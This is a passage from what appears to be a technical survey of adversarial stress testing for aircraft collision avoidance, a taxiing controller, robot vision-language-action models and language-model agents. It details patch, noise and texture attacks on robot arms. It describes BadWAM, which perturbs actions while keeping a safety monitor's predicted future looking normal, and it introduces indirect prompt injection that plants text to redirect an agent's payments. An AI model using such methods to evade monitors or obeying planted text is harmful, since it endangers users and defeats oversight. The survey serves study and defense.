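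The gap between the bonus and the penalty has to be large. Otherwise the adversary does best by leaving the agent alone, because small disturbances are the most likely. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) add a fixed penalty for episodes without a collision. When they cut it from 10,000 to 500, the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 96% to 45%, but the disturbances became more likely.

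Lee and colleagues solve the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbance sequences it has tried:

1. Starting from the initial state, the search moves down the tree. In each state s, it picks the disturbance x with the highest Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x)). Q is the average total reward that followed this choice, and N counts visits. The second term favours disturbances that it has rarely tried.
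2. When it reaches a state that is not in the tree, it adds that state.
3. It plays out the rest of the episode with random disturbances.
4. It uses the result to update Q for every choice along the path.

The search does not need gradients or even access to the simulator's state. The collision avoidance software was a compiled program with hidden state, so Lee and colleagues had the search choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. Replaying the same seeds returns the simulator to the same state.

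Deep reinforcement learning is the main alternative. It takes longer to train but can produce an adversary that works from many starting states.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the aviation standards body RTCA accepted in 2018 as the successor to TCAS. The simulated sensors had no noise. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following the system's instructions, so it changed the environment rather than the observations.

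A failure meant two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. With the same computing time, random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then chose the manoeuvres, so the 18% is not an accident rate.

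In some of the three-aircraft failures, the aircraft coordinated in pairs, and each received conflicting messages from the other two. The system then instructed all three to fly at the same vertical rate, which kept them at similar heights as they converged. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel and rewarded the search for making only one of them fail. Of 27,000 sequences, 28 caused a near-collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, while a search for the reverse found 39. A developer could use the same approach to look for failures in a retrained agent that its predecessor did not have.

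### The taxiing controller

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applies the method to camera images. The agent steers a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Once a second, it receives an image from a camera on the right wing. Software removes the sky and the aircraft's nose, shrinks the image to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, and shifts the average brightness to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small neural network uses the processed image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, d, and its heading, θ. The controller then sets the rudder to 0.015d + 0.008θ.

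In 400 runs without disturbances, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline after 20 seconds, and never much more than 1 metre.

An adversary that chose 128 pixel changes every second would face an enormous search. Julian and colleagues reduced its choice to one number, in a division of labour similar to PA-AD's director and actor:

1. The adversary picks δ. Its size is the l-infinity limit for this image, and its sign is the direction in which to push the rudder.
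2. Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks, finds the pixel change within that limit that moves the rudder command furthest in the chosen direction.
3. The simulator applies the rudder command and moves the aircraft to its next position.

Marabou only checks whether any change within δ can move the output by at least ε, and supplies such a change if one exists. The team ran this check for ten values of ε in parallel, narrowed the search to the interval between the largest "yes" and the smallest "no", and repeated the process until the interval was narrower than 0.003. This search can't get stuck on a local peak as PGD can. But it needs the network's parameters, and it was practical partly because the network had only 32 nonlinear units.

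The likelihood of a disturbed image is the normal density at δ. The published figures match a σ of 0.01. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 10 metres from the centreline before travelling 200 metres along the taxiway.

### What the search found

These are results from Monte Carlo tree search. With two choices, the adversary must push left or right at full strength on every step, while the other rows also allow weaker pushes or none:

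| Choices of δ per step | Largest δ | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.027 | none found | – |
| 2 | 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 35 | −215.9 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 46 | −249.5 |

A tester looking for the smallest harmful limit δ would report 0.028. But the most likely sequence in the table has the largest δ, because eleven 4σ disturbances reduce the log-likelihood less than twenty-six 2.8σ disturbances do.

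At 0.040, the adversary can force the aircraft off the taxiway by pushing constantly in one direction, but at 0.035 it has to plan. It turned the aircraft right, then sharply left, so that the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. Julian and colleagues suspected that the gap mattered and replayed the attack from different points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the taxiway's edge only when it crossed between dashes. The perturbations also darkened the lines at the taxiway's edges. From these findings, a developer can see which images the network handles badly.

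The last two rows show that the search did not always find the likeliest failure. An adversary with three choices can do everything it could with two, so its best log-likelihood cannot be below −147.9, yet the search returned −215.9. With six choices, a DQN adversary did better than tree search, at −166.7, but took 24 to 36 hours instead of one to six. It also trained from many starting positions, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

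As a baseline, the team replaced Marabou with a random search that tried 5,000 pixel patterns per step and used the one that moved the rudder most. This took about as much computing time as Marabou. With a maximum δ of 0.035, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres. Since the tree search was otherwise unchanged, the result shows that optimizing the image mattered. However, random search is a weak baseline with 128 pixels. A test with PGD would have shown whether the team needed a proof tool.

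The log-likelihoods in the table can also mislead when sequences differ in length, because they depend on the units of δ. When δ is measured in units of σ, the normal density subtracts a constant 0.919 at each step, in addition to the penalty for the disturbance. Measuring δ in brightness units instead adds 4.6 per step, so the 26-step sequence scores −6.1 and the 11-step sequence −47.5, which reverses their order. To compare sequences of different lengths, a tester should leave out the constant and count only the drop in log-likelihood relative to no disturbance. That drop is 88 nats for the 11-step sequence and 102 for the 26-step sequence, so the 11-step sequence is likelier.

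### When the disturbance model is wrong

The most likely failure depends on how likely the tester assumes each disturbance is. Suppose the sensor errors in the first example follow a Laplace distribution with the same σ, which makes large errors more common. The log-likelihood of an error then falls in proportion to its size rather than its square. The 4σ shock lowers the log-likelihood by 5.7 nats and the sixteen nudges lower it by 22.6, so the shock is over 20 million times more likely.

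The assumption that errors are independent across steps matters just as much. If dirt on a lens causes the same 1σ error on all sixteen steps, there is only one random draw, and under the Gaussian model the sequence's log-likelihood is half a nat below that of an error-free sequence, instead of 8 nats below.

Another problem with the taxiing model is that it scores a perturbation's strength but not its pattern. If each of the 128 pixels had its own independent error with a σ of 0.01, moving all of them by 0.04 would lower the log-likelihood by 1,024 nats per step instead of 8. Ordinary camera noise would almost never produce the pattern that Marabou computes. The log-likelihoods therefore rank attacks by strength and duration but do not measure how often a real camera would cause such a failure. Julian and colleagues suggest skid marks and reflective puddles as disturbances for later work.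 *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) takes a related approach, using a generative model to produce the runway images.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, acknowledge that the method needs accurate models of everything in the scenario. Warner and colleagues try to avoid this requirement in their tests of a commercial self-driving truck by using the disturbance model as a specification for the sensors instead of a description of them. In this model, the error in a nearby vehicle's position is Gaussian, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 plus 2% of the distance. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet this specification should be at least as safe as the simulations suggest.

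That is a sensible way to set a budget, but limiting the size of errors is not enough to support the argument, because the simulated errors are independent from step to step. A real sensor with smaller errors that all point the same way could be more dangerous, so the specification would also have to limit how long an error persists.

### From one failure to a failure probability

Koren and colleagues note that the probability of the likeliest failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure. The overall probability of failure can be higher, because it is the sum over all sequences that fail, and there may be very many of them.

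In the earlier example of sixteen steps with Gaussian errors, suppose one agent fails if its errors add up to at least 16σ, and another fails if any single error reaches 4σ. For both agents, the log-likelihood of the likeliest failure is 8 nats below that of a run with no errors. But the first agent's failure probability is about 0.00003 and the second's is about 0.0005, because the large error can occur at any of the sixteen steps. AST would rank the two agents as equal, although the second fails about sixteen times as often.

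The direct way to estimate a failure probability is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws disturbances from the model and counts failures. This is slow when failures are rare. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) needed two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core, to estimate a simulated lunar lander's probability of missing its pad at 0.00000056.

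Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. It draws disturbances from a different distribution q, under which failures are common, and weights each failure by p/q to correct for the change. For the agent that fails at a total error of 16σ, the tester can shift the average error to 1σ on every step. About half the runs then fail, and each failure has a weight of at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. The weighted average over all runs, which estimates the failure probability, is about 0.00003. Plain simulation would need roughly 32,000 runs to produce one failure.

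In this case, the most likely failure showed where to shift the distribution. But if q almost never produces some other kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a neural network to choose q separately for each state and fits it to the whole range of failures. On an inverted pendulum that can fall either way, the network learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model of where the system fails, which predicts failures with fewer simulations.

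### Sampling many different failures

A search for the best sequence tends to return many versions of the same failure. Repeating it with new random seeds may not help if one failure is much easier to find than the rest. Several later methods therefore sample from the distribution of failures, in which each failing sequence appears in proportion to its likelihood.

One way is to follow gradients through the simulator from several starting points, as Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, do. This requires a simulator that can supply gradients. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), the method from the lunar lander study, does not:

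1. It draws disturbance sequences from the assumed model, simulates them and records how close each came to failure.
2. It trains a diffusion model to generate sequences that come a requested distance from failure.
3. It requests sequences closer to failure, simulates them and sets a stricter threshold based on the worst 30% or 50%.
4. It retrains the model on all sequences that meet the threshold, and repeats until the threshold reaches failure.

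To test the method, the team collected 1,000 real failures by Monte Carlo sampling and measured coverage, the share of those failures that had a generated sequence close by. On the lunar lander, DiFS covered 88% and AST 3%. On an F-16 system that prevents crashes into the ground, DiFS covered 98% and AST 0.2%. AST's low coverage is expected because it is meant to find one failure, but a developer who fixed only that failure would leave most of the others in place.

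*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies this approach to observation errors that cause collisions at a four-way intersection. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that steering a diffusion model toward failures is a form of importance sampling.

Warner and colleagues compared the methods on the commercial truck, in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in front of it and the adversary alters that vehicle's perceived position:

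| Method | Test runs | Share ending in collision | Average log-likelihood of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

AST found collisions far more often than DiFS, but DiFS found much likelier ones, even though AST is supposed to maximize likelihood. This is partly because the AST adversary's disturbances began with errors to the right, which lowered the likelihood for no benefit, since a collision required errors to the left.

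Both methods steer toward collisions, so neither 94.6% nor 3.1% is the truck's failure probability. The Monte Carlo row shows no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts that probability below about 0.15% under this disturbance model, with 95% confidence.

To deal with near-duplicates, Warner and colleagues grouped 300 AST failures by their main patterns of error. They found three groups and computed a typical error sequence for each. These sequences caused collisions in every scenario the researchers tried, so a developer can study three patterns instead of 300 recordings.

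They also asked whether the truck could have avoided the nine collisions that DiFS found, and classed four as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it could. But on average, the required braking exceeded that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. A planner that allowed for errors in the other vehicle's position might have braked earlier, so some of those four may still be failures of the planner.

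## Robot arms steered by vision-language-action models: noise, patches and textures

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer of the cabinet", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks.

An action is a short list of numbers that sets how far the gripper moves, how it turns, and whether it opens or closes. OpenVLA predicts these numbers one at a time as tokens, much as a language model predicts words. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs the actions for several steps at once. π0 and π0.5 start from random numbers and repeatedly adjust them into a sequence of actions, a method called flow matching.

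A chunk is a run of actions produced together. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT with chunks of eight steps at 20 steps per second, so each set of images controlled the arm for 0.4 seconds. One perturbed set can therefore spoil eight actions.

### What LIBERO measures

Most of the attacks below use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. The table gives the step limits from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*:

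| Suite | What differs between tasks | Example | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | where the objects are | put the bowl that is between the plate and the ramekin on the plate | 220 |
| Object | which object to move | put the alphabet soup in the basket | 280 |
| Goal | what to do with the same scene | open the middle drawer | 300 |
| Long | longer tasks, often with several stages | put the book in the back of the caddy | 520 |

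A run succeeds only if the robot finishes the task within the limit. Attack papers often report the share of runs that fail and call it the attack success rate. That figure includes runs that the robot would have failed without the attack, and VLA models fail often enough for this to matter.

### Three kinds of budget

An adversary can add faint noise to the whole image, place a printed patch in view, or change the texture of a surface. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, tested both noise and patches. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RefCloth*, designed a tablecloth. Their budgets limit different things:

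| Perturbation | Limit on colour | Limit on place | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (Ye and colleagues) | 8 of 255 levels per value | none | edit the camera feed at every step |
| Patch (Ye and colleagues) | none | about 3.5% of the image, in a fixed position | put a printed card in view |
| Tablecloth (Liu and colleagues) | 64 of 255 levels per value | a cloth of 60 by 40 cm | lay a cloth under the objects |

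No single norm ranks these budgets fairly. In a 224-by-224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, noise at the full limit has an l2 size of about 12, a patch that shifts the pixels it covers by half the brightness range has one of about 36, and a cloth that fills a fifth of the image can reach about 44. But the patch and the cloth are easier to deliver, because the attacker has to place them only once.

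The cloth's limit also applies to the cloth, not the image. In the simulated runs, the cloth typically filled 12% to 24% of the main camera's image and 23% to 41% of the image from a second camera on the robot's wrist. The cloth fills more of the wrist camera's view as the gripper descends and brings the camera closer.

### Making a printed object work from many views

A pattern computed for one image may stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation, chooses the pattern with the best average result over many simulated viewing conditions. If t is a random change of viewing conditions and L is the attack's loss, the adversary looks for the pattern p that minimizes

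E[ L(t(p)) ]

Suppose a model scores the correct object 0.3 higher than the alternative. Pattern A cuts this margin by 0.9 from one camera position but has no effect from two others. Pattern B cuts it by 0.4 from all three. An adversary that optimizes for the first position alone picks A, which fails from the other two. An adversary that optimizes for the average cut across all three positions picks B, because its average is 0.4 and A's is 0.3. B changes the model's choice from every position.

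For a printed patch, Ye and colleagues build the viewing conditions as follows:

1. They map each point (u, v) of the flat patch to an image position (x, y) with a 3-by-3 matrix H, using λ(x, y, 1)ᵀ = H(u, v, 1)ᵀ. This makes the patch appear tilted or distant, as it would to the camera.
2. They print a colour chart, photograph it with the robot's camera, and fit a polynomial that predicts how each printed colour will look.
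3. They vary the brightness at random and add Gaussian noise, to imitate changes in the light and in the camera.
4. They update the patch with gradients computed through these steps.

At each training step, Liu and colleagues vary the texture's position on the cloth by rotating the pattern by a random angle, mirroring it half the time and shifting it slightly. The two cameras then see the same altered pattern from their different positions. A texture trained on four tasks lowered π0.5's success rate by an average of 43.75 percentage points with this variation, compared with 12.25 points without it. A texture trained with the variation on only one task lowered it by 44.25 points, so varying the pattern's position evidently mattered far more than collecting images from more tasks.

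### DURA: patches that look like ordinary pictures

Optimized patches often look like coloured static, which a person in the room might notice. DURA, an attack by Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, uses a diffusion model to keep the patch looking like a picture. SHIFT generates whole false frames in a similar way, whereas DURA only generates the contents of the patch. The adversary picks a target action, such as staying still, and proceeds as follows:

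1. It compresses an ordinary picture into a short code and partly covers that code with noise.
2. It mixes the code with the one the ordinary picture would have at this stage, in a ratio of 80 to 20, and removes a little noise.
3. It turns the code back into a patch, pastes the patch into frames from several runs, and measures how far the model's actions are from the target.
4. It moves the code in the direction that reduces this distance and returns to the second step.

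With white-box access, the direction in the last step comes from a gradient. With black-box access, the adversary sees only the model's actions, so it tries K random variations of the code and computes

g = (1/K) Σₖ (Lₖ − b) · √α / √(1 − α) · εₖ

Here εₖ is the random noise in variation k, Lₖ is the resulting loss, b is a reference loss that makes the estimate less erratic, and α depends on how much noise remains in the code. Variations with high losses contribute most to g, so moving the code against g moves it away from them. Han and colleagues used K = 2,048 and 100 updates, for a total of 204,800 candidate patches. If the adversary tests each patch on 16 frames, the batch size in their timing experiment, the model must run about 3.3 million times.

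### How the baselines change DURA's results

The table gives the share of runs that OpenVLA failed, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The team made the patches for the middle column on a model trained in simulation, and those for the last column on a model trained on recordings of real robots. The paper labels the second set "physical", but both columns come from simulated runs, so the last column does not measure failures on a real arm.

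| Condition | Patches made on a simulation-trained model | Patches made on a model trained on real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Unoptimized patch | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| TMA-NES, black-box | 42.3% | 39.3% |
| DURA, black-box | 86.0% | 79.3% |
| TMA, white-box | 99.8% | 86.6% |
| DURA, white-box | 100% | 100% |

For the black-box attack, Han and colleagues are only partly right that the first two rows confirm that the optimized pattern caused the failures, and not the mere presence of a patch. Of the attack's 86.0 points, 23.5 come from the policy's own failures, another 16 from an ordinary patch, and 46.5 from the optimization.

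The robot still succeeds in 60.5% of runs with an ordinary patch. If the runs that fail with that patch also fail with an optimized one, the black-box attack is still strong, stopping about three-quarters of the remaining successes, or two-thirds in the last column. The white-box attack stops all of them.

The failure rate with an ordinary patch also varies by suite. On Spatial it was 27%, and black-box DURA raised it to 100%. On Long it was already 67%, and black-box DURA raised it to 80%, or to 74% with the patches made on real recordings. If each figure comes from 100 runs, the difference between 67% and 74% could easily be chance.

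TMA-NES, the only other black-box attack on OpenVLA in the comparison, did about as much damage as an ordinary, unoptimized patch. DURA's lead of about 40 points over TMA-NES is therefore close to its lead over the unoptimized patch.

Han and colleagues also counted how often the robot carried out the target action, which is closer to what the adversary wanted. This happened on 25.0% of steps without a patch, 67.3% under the black-box attack and 82.0% under the white-box attack. The ordinary patch would have been the matched control here, since any patch might make the robot stand still more often.

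In white-box tests on Spatial, a patch covering 1% of the image had little effect, but the failure rate was 77% with a 2% patch and 99% with a 5% patch.

### RefCloth: one tablecloth for several models

Liu and colleagues made their texture on OpenVLA-OFT and then tested it, unchanged, on π0 and π0.5. They did not query either model while designing it. Since the three models produce actions differently, they did not aim for a particular action. They looked for a texture that moves OpenVLA-OFT's internal activations as far as possible from their values with a plain cloth:

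D(θ) = (1/m) ‖ z(θ) − z₀ ‖²

Here θ describes the texture, z(θ) contains the m activations the model uses to compute its actions, and z₀ contains the same activations for the plain cloth. Penalties discourage strong and jagged patterns.

Optimizing the texture requires a differentiable renderer, whose images differ slightly from LIBERO's. Even with a plain cloth, switching renderers changed the activations by 9% to 26%. Liu and colleagues therefore computed both z(θ) and z₀ with the differentiable renderer, so that this constant difference largely cancels. When they computed z₀ with LIBERO's renderer instead, the attack on π0.5 weakened from 43.75 points to 31.25.

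The controls separate the effect of the cloth from that of the pattern. Three random patterns had the same average and maximum colour change as the optimized one and nearly the same roughness. Each entry is the average share of successful runs:

| Condition | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No cloth | 89.75% | 94.00% |
| Plain cloth | 75.75% | 92.75% |
| Random patterns | 56.00% | 86.42% |
| RefCloth | 13.25% | 49.00% |

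Compared with a plain cloth, RefCloth cut success by 62.50 points on π0 and 43.75 on π0.5. Random patterns cut it by 19.75 and 6.33 points, so the optimization accounts for the remaining 42.75 and 37.42 points. The total drop was much larger on π0, but the optimization did similar damage to both models. Much of the difference comes from π0's trouble with unfamiliar tablecloths in general. A plain cloth alone cut π0's success on Long from 79% to 43%.

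The texture in the table was also slightly better than a typical one. Over four training runs with different random seeds, the average loss for π0.5 was 39.56 points.

The cloth's size explains much of its effect on π0. Under an earlier attack, EDPA, which used patches, π0's success rate was 49.25%. When Liu and colleagues applied EDPA's method to the cloth, the rate fell to 14.25%, almost as low as with RefCloth. RefCloth had a clearer advantage on π0.5, whose success rate was 49.00% with RefCloth and 57.00% with EDPA.

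To see which camera mattered, the team tested π0.5 on the Object suite with the patterned cloth in one view and the plain cloth in the other. Success was 98% with the plain cloth in both views, 88% with the pattern in the main view only, 75% with it in the wrist view only, and 34% with it in both. The two single-view losses add up to 33 percentage points, but the loss with the pattern in both views was 64. A developer who tested each camera alone would badly underestimate the danger. The results also suggest that keeping the pattern out of one camera's view would prevent much of the harm.

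### Optimizing on the states the attack produces

DURA and RefCloth compute a pattern from recorded frames, which do not show where the robot will move under attack. For example, if the recorded action is to close the gripper but the perturbation has pushed the arm five centimetres to the left, copying that action closes the gripper on empty air.

Ye and colleagues address this with TRACO, which alternates between running the robot and updating the perturbation. Their adversary wants the robot to complete a different task from the one the user requested. For example, the user asks it to put cream cheese in a bowl, and the attack should make it turn on the stove. One round works as follows:

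1. The adversary runs the model on the user's instruction with the current perturbation and records the positions that the robot reaches.
2. It compares the gripper's path with a successful run of the stove task and finds the last checkpoint before the two paths are more than 4 cm apart.
3. At that checkpoint and the earlier ones, it gives the model the clean image and the instruction to turn on the stove, and records the model's output.
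4. It uses PGD to adjust the perturbation, so that the model gives nearly the same output for the perturbed image and the user's instruction.

The loss in the last step is ½(F² + P²), where F is the average mismatch at the latest matching checkpoints and P is the average at the earlier ones. Squaring gives more weight to the larger average, so the adversary works on the point where progress stopped without undoing the steps that led there.

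The perturbation stays the same throughout a run and across the tested layouts of a task. The table shows how often it made the robot complete the attacker's task, averaged over five models. The unseen layouts were not used to construct the perturbation.

| Method | Noise, seen layouts | Noise, unseen layouts | Patch, seen layouts | Patch, unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise or patch | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
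| Optimized on recorded frames | 46.9% | 43.2% | 46.6% | 46.2% |
| TRACO | 85.2% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 50.6% |

These figures are easier to interpret than DURA's because the robot almost never completes the attacker's task by accident. The gain is large for noise and modest for patches. For one model, TRACO's patches did worse on unseen layouts than patches from recorded frames (18.0% compared with 23.2%). The noise and patch columns use different pairs of tasks, so they don't show which kind of perturbation is stronger.

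Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. For one model, TRACO took about 89 minutes per task to make the noise, while the method using recorded frames took 396. In another test on that model, noise optimized on the initial recordings succeeded in 35.2% of runs on unseen layouts. Recording new states each round raised this to 54.8%, and focusing on the point where progress stopped raised it to 79.6%.

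TRACO still optimizes for one wording of the user's instruction. In a second simulator, SimplerEnv, its strongest patch attack redirected the robot in 72.8% of runs on seen layouts, but in only 19.6% with a reworded instruction. On LIBERO, the noise attack's success rate barely changed with rewording, at 81.2%.

TRACO needs white-box access and dozens of practice runs. Wang and colleagues' adversary needs much less, using only the first 10 to 40 frames of one run and some of the model's internal information. It places the patch where the model's attention is strongest, then optimizes it to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path sharply. OpenVLA failed 81.0% of runs on average when the adversary had 30 frames, and 58.7% when it had 10. These figures include runs that OpenVLA would have failed without a patch.

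### What remains after the patch is gone

If someone notices a patch and takes it away, the robot continues from wherever the attack has left it. Wu and colleagues measured how much harm remains at that point. They put an EDPA patch covering about 5% of the image in both camera views of OpenVLA-OFT and used the simulator to separate its immediate effect from its lasting one:

1. They found the onset of the attack, which is when the patch first changes the robot's actions clearly more than a random patch does, for two chunks in a row.
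2. They saved the simulator's state at onset and after one, two and five more chunks.
3. They restored each saved state, removed the patch, and let the same model continue with the same number of steps left.
4. They did the same from states that the robot had reached under four other conditions.

The first condition had no perturbation and the second had a random patch. The other two added random errors to the robot's actions, equal in size to those the adversarial patch caused. In one, the errors changed direction at each chunk, and in the other they always pushed the same way. The table shows how often the robot still finished the task after five chunks, or two seconds:

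| Condition before removal | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 100% | 100% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Action errors in changing directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Action errors in one direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Adversarial patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |

Two seconds of attack left the robot unable to finish most tasks, even when it received only clean images afterward. Equally large random errors did far less lasting harm, so the direction of the adversarial errors must have mattered. Wu and colleagues could not identify what made the resulting positions so hard to recover from.

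Every failed run ran out of steps and no object left the workspace, so the lasting harm was not physical damage. On Long, the attack typically began around step 58, so five chunks would end near step 98. With the usual limit of 520 steps, more than 20 seconds would remain. The two lost seconds are therefore unlikely to explain the failures. The model probably got stuck in positions that were rare in its training, and a test with a longer limit would show whether it eventually gets out of them.

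The method depends on restoring the simulator exactly. A standard LIBERO snapshot omits the gripper controller's internal command, the latest camera images and some details of the scene. Without them, two runs restored from the same snapshot could diverge before the tester changed anything. Wu and colleagues also saved these items and checked that a restored run repeated every action of the original.

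Defenses also work less well when they start late. The team trained an add-on that helps the model act correctly while the patch is still in view. When they switched it on one chunk after the onset, the robot finished 47.4% of the Long runs, compared with 7.7% without it. When they waited five chunks, it finished only 20.5%. Ordinary training on patched images worked about as well, at 48.7% and 21.8%. With 26 runs per test, small differences mean little, but the drop from the longer delay is clear. A detector that takes two seconds to respond would lose much of the benefit.

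### BadWAM: when the predicted future looks normal

Some newer models, called world-action models, predict what the cameras will soon show as well as what the arm should do. A monitor could stop the robot if the predicted future looks dangerous, but this safety check works only if the actions match the prediction. For example, a model might predict that the gripper will lift a bowl while its actions knock the bowl over.

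Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, look for image noise that causes such a mismatch. At each decision, the adversary maximizes

D_act − λ · D_img

where D_act measures how far the actions move from those for the clean image, and D_img does the same for the predicted frames. Setting λ to zero gives a plain attack on the actions. The adversary sees only the model's outputs, so it estimates the slope from pairs of queries, as the gradient generator for the power grid did. It uses 17 queries per decision, and the noise stays within about 8 of 255 levels.

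The table shows success on LIBERO for two models that predict future frames. The joint model predicts frames and actions together, while the IDM model predicts the frames first and then derives the actions from them.

| Condition | Joint model | IDM model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| Random noise | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Attack that preserves the predicted future | 63.0% | 67.0% |
| Attack on actions only | 61.5% | 66.1% |
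| White-box attack | 49.2% | 52.8% |

Li and colleagues describe random noise as much weaker than their attacks, but it caused about three-quarters as much damage. Their random values were spread evenly over the allowed range, so many were well below the limit. These models are fragile under almost any noise of this size, and the black-box search adds only eight or nine points over random noise. The white-box row shows that a better search can do considerably more damage.

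The evidence that the preserving attack leaves the predicted future intact is weaker still. In a comparison of the two black-box attacks, the plain one moved the predicted frames by an average distance of 14.01, and the preserving one by 13.04. The preserving attack moved them less on 39 of the 40 tasks, but a 7% average reduction does not leave the prediction nearly intact. Judging whether a monitor would miss the attack would require comparing 13.04 with the distances caused by harmless changes, such as a flicker in the lighting.

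The attack is also slow. With the joint model, each decision took 2.59 seconds with a budget of one perturbation query and 28.68 seconds with a budget of 32. A simulator can pause while the adversary searches, but a real arm would keep moving or visibly stop. Li and colleagues point out that their prototype also spent time collecting statistics. They did not try the attack on a real robot, because they could not limit the consequences in advance.

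### Do the simulated results carry over to real arms?

Three of the teams printed their patches and tested them on real robots. Han and colleagues instructed a Franka arm to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the DURA patch entered the camera's view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. The demonstration is convincing but limited, as the paper gives no success rate.

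Ye and colleagues told a small SO-101 arm to pick up a toy bee and used patches to try to make it pick up a watch instead. The TRACO patch succeeded in 8 of 15 runs, and a patch optimized on recorded frames succeeded in 4 of 15. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. TRACO's 53% success rate is close to the 48% measured in simulation for the same type of model on unseen layouts, but with 15 runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%.

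In the largest test, Wang and colleagues mounted an 18 cm square patch facing the camera and ran OpenVLA 50 times per condition. The patch cut the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. These drops are much too large to be due to chance and are similar in size to those in simulation.

They cannot all be attributed to the optimization, because the team did not test an ordinary printed patch. In the simulated tests by Wu and colleagues, a random patch cut OpenVLA's success on Long from 54.2% to 24.2%, and the adversarial patch cut it to 0.8%. If the real arm is equally sensitive to unfamiliar objects, a printed photograph in the same place might cause about half of the damage.

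Real conditions can also weaken an attack, because cloth wrinkles, people move lamps, and the arm or an object may block the patch. Liu and colleagues name printed cloth, real lighting and camera calibration as the next things to test. They measured a shift between two renderers for a plain cloth, which gives some idea of how much a real camera could change the model's input.

None of the three teams tested the same patch on a real arm and in a simulated copy of the same scene, so their results don't show how well the rate in simulation predicts the rate on a real arm. Testing this would require four conditions in both settings: no patch, a plain card, a random pattern and the optimized patch. If the optimized patch outperformed the random pattern by a similar amount in both, simulation would be a reasonable predictor for that robot and scene.

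## Language-model agents: text and images planted in what the agent reads

A language-model agent acts by calling tools. To pay a bill, it calls one tool to open the bill, reads the result, and calls another to send the money. Each tool result is an observation, and many observations contain text written by strangers, such as emails, hotel reviews, web pages and shared documents. An adversary who can write to one of these sources can plant text that leads the agent to do something the user never asked for, such as paying the adversary's account. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the adversary never talks to the agent and only alters something the agent will read.

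*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as a perturbed observation. At step t, a tool returns o′ₜ instead of the correct observation oₜ. The perturbed observation o′ₜ contains the original data and the planted text. The agent chooses each action based on its whole history (the developer's instructions, the user's request and every earlier action and observation), so the planted text can influence every later step. However, the adversary cannot choose when the attack happens, because the planted text has no effect until the agent reads it.

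Refusing to continue is not a good defense against planted text. Refusal solves the problem when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful, but here the user's request is innocent, and the bill with the planted text may also contain the amount the agent needs. The agent has to ignore the planted text and use the rest of the document.

### A budget without a norm

Pixels and meter readings are numbers, so a tester can limit how far each one moves. Text has no equivalent. Changing one digit of an account number is about the smallest edit possible, and it can send a payment to a stranger. Replacing every word of a review with a synonym changes most of the characters and may have no effect at all. Testers therefore limit other things:

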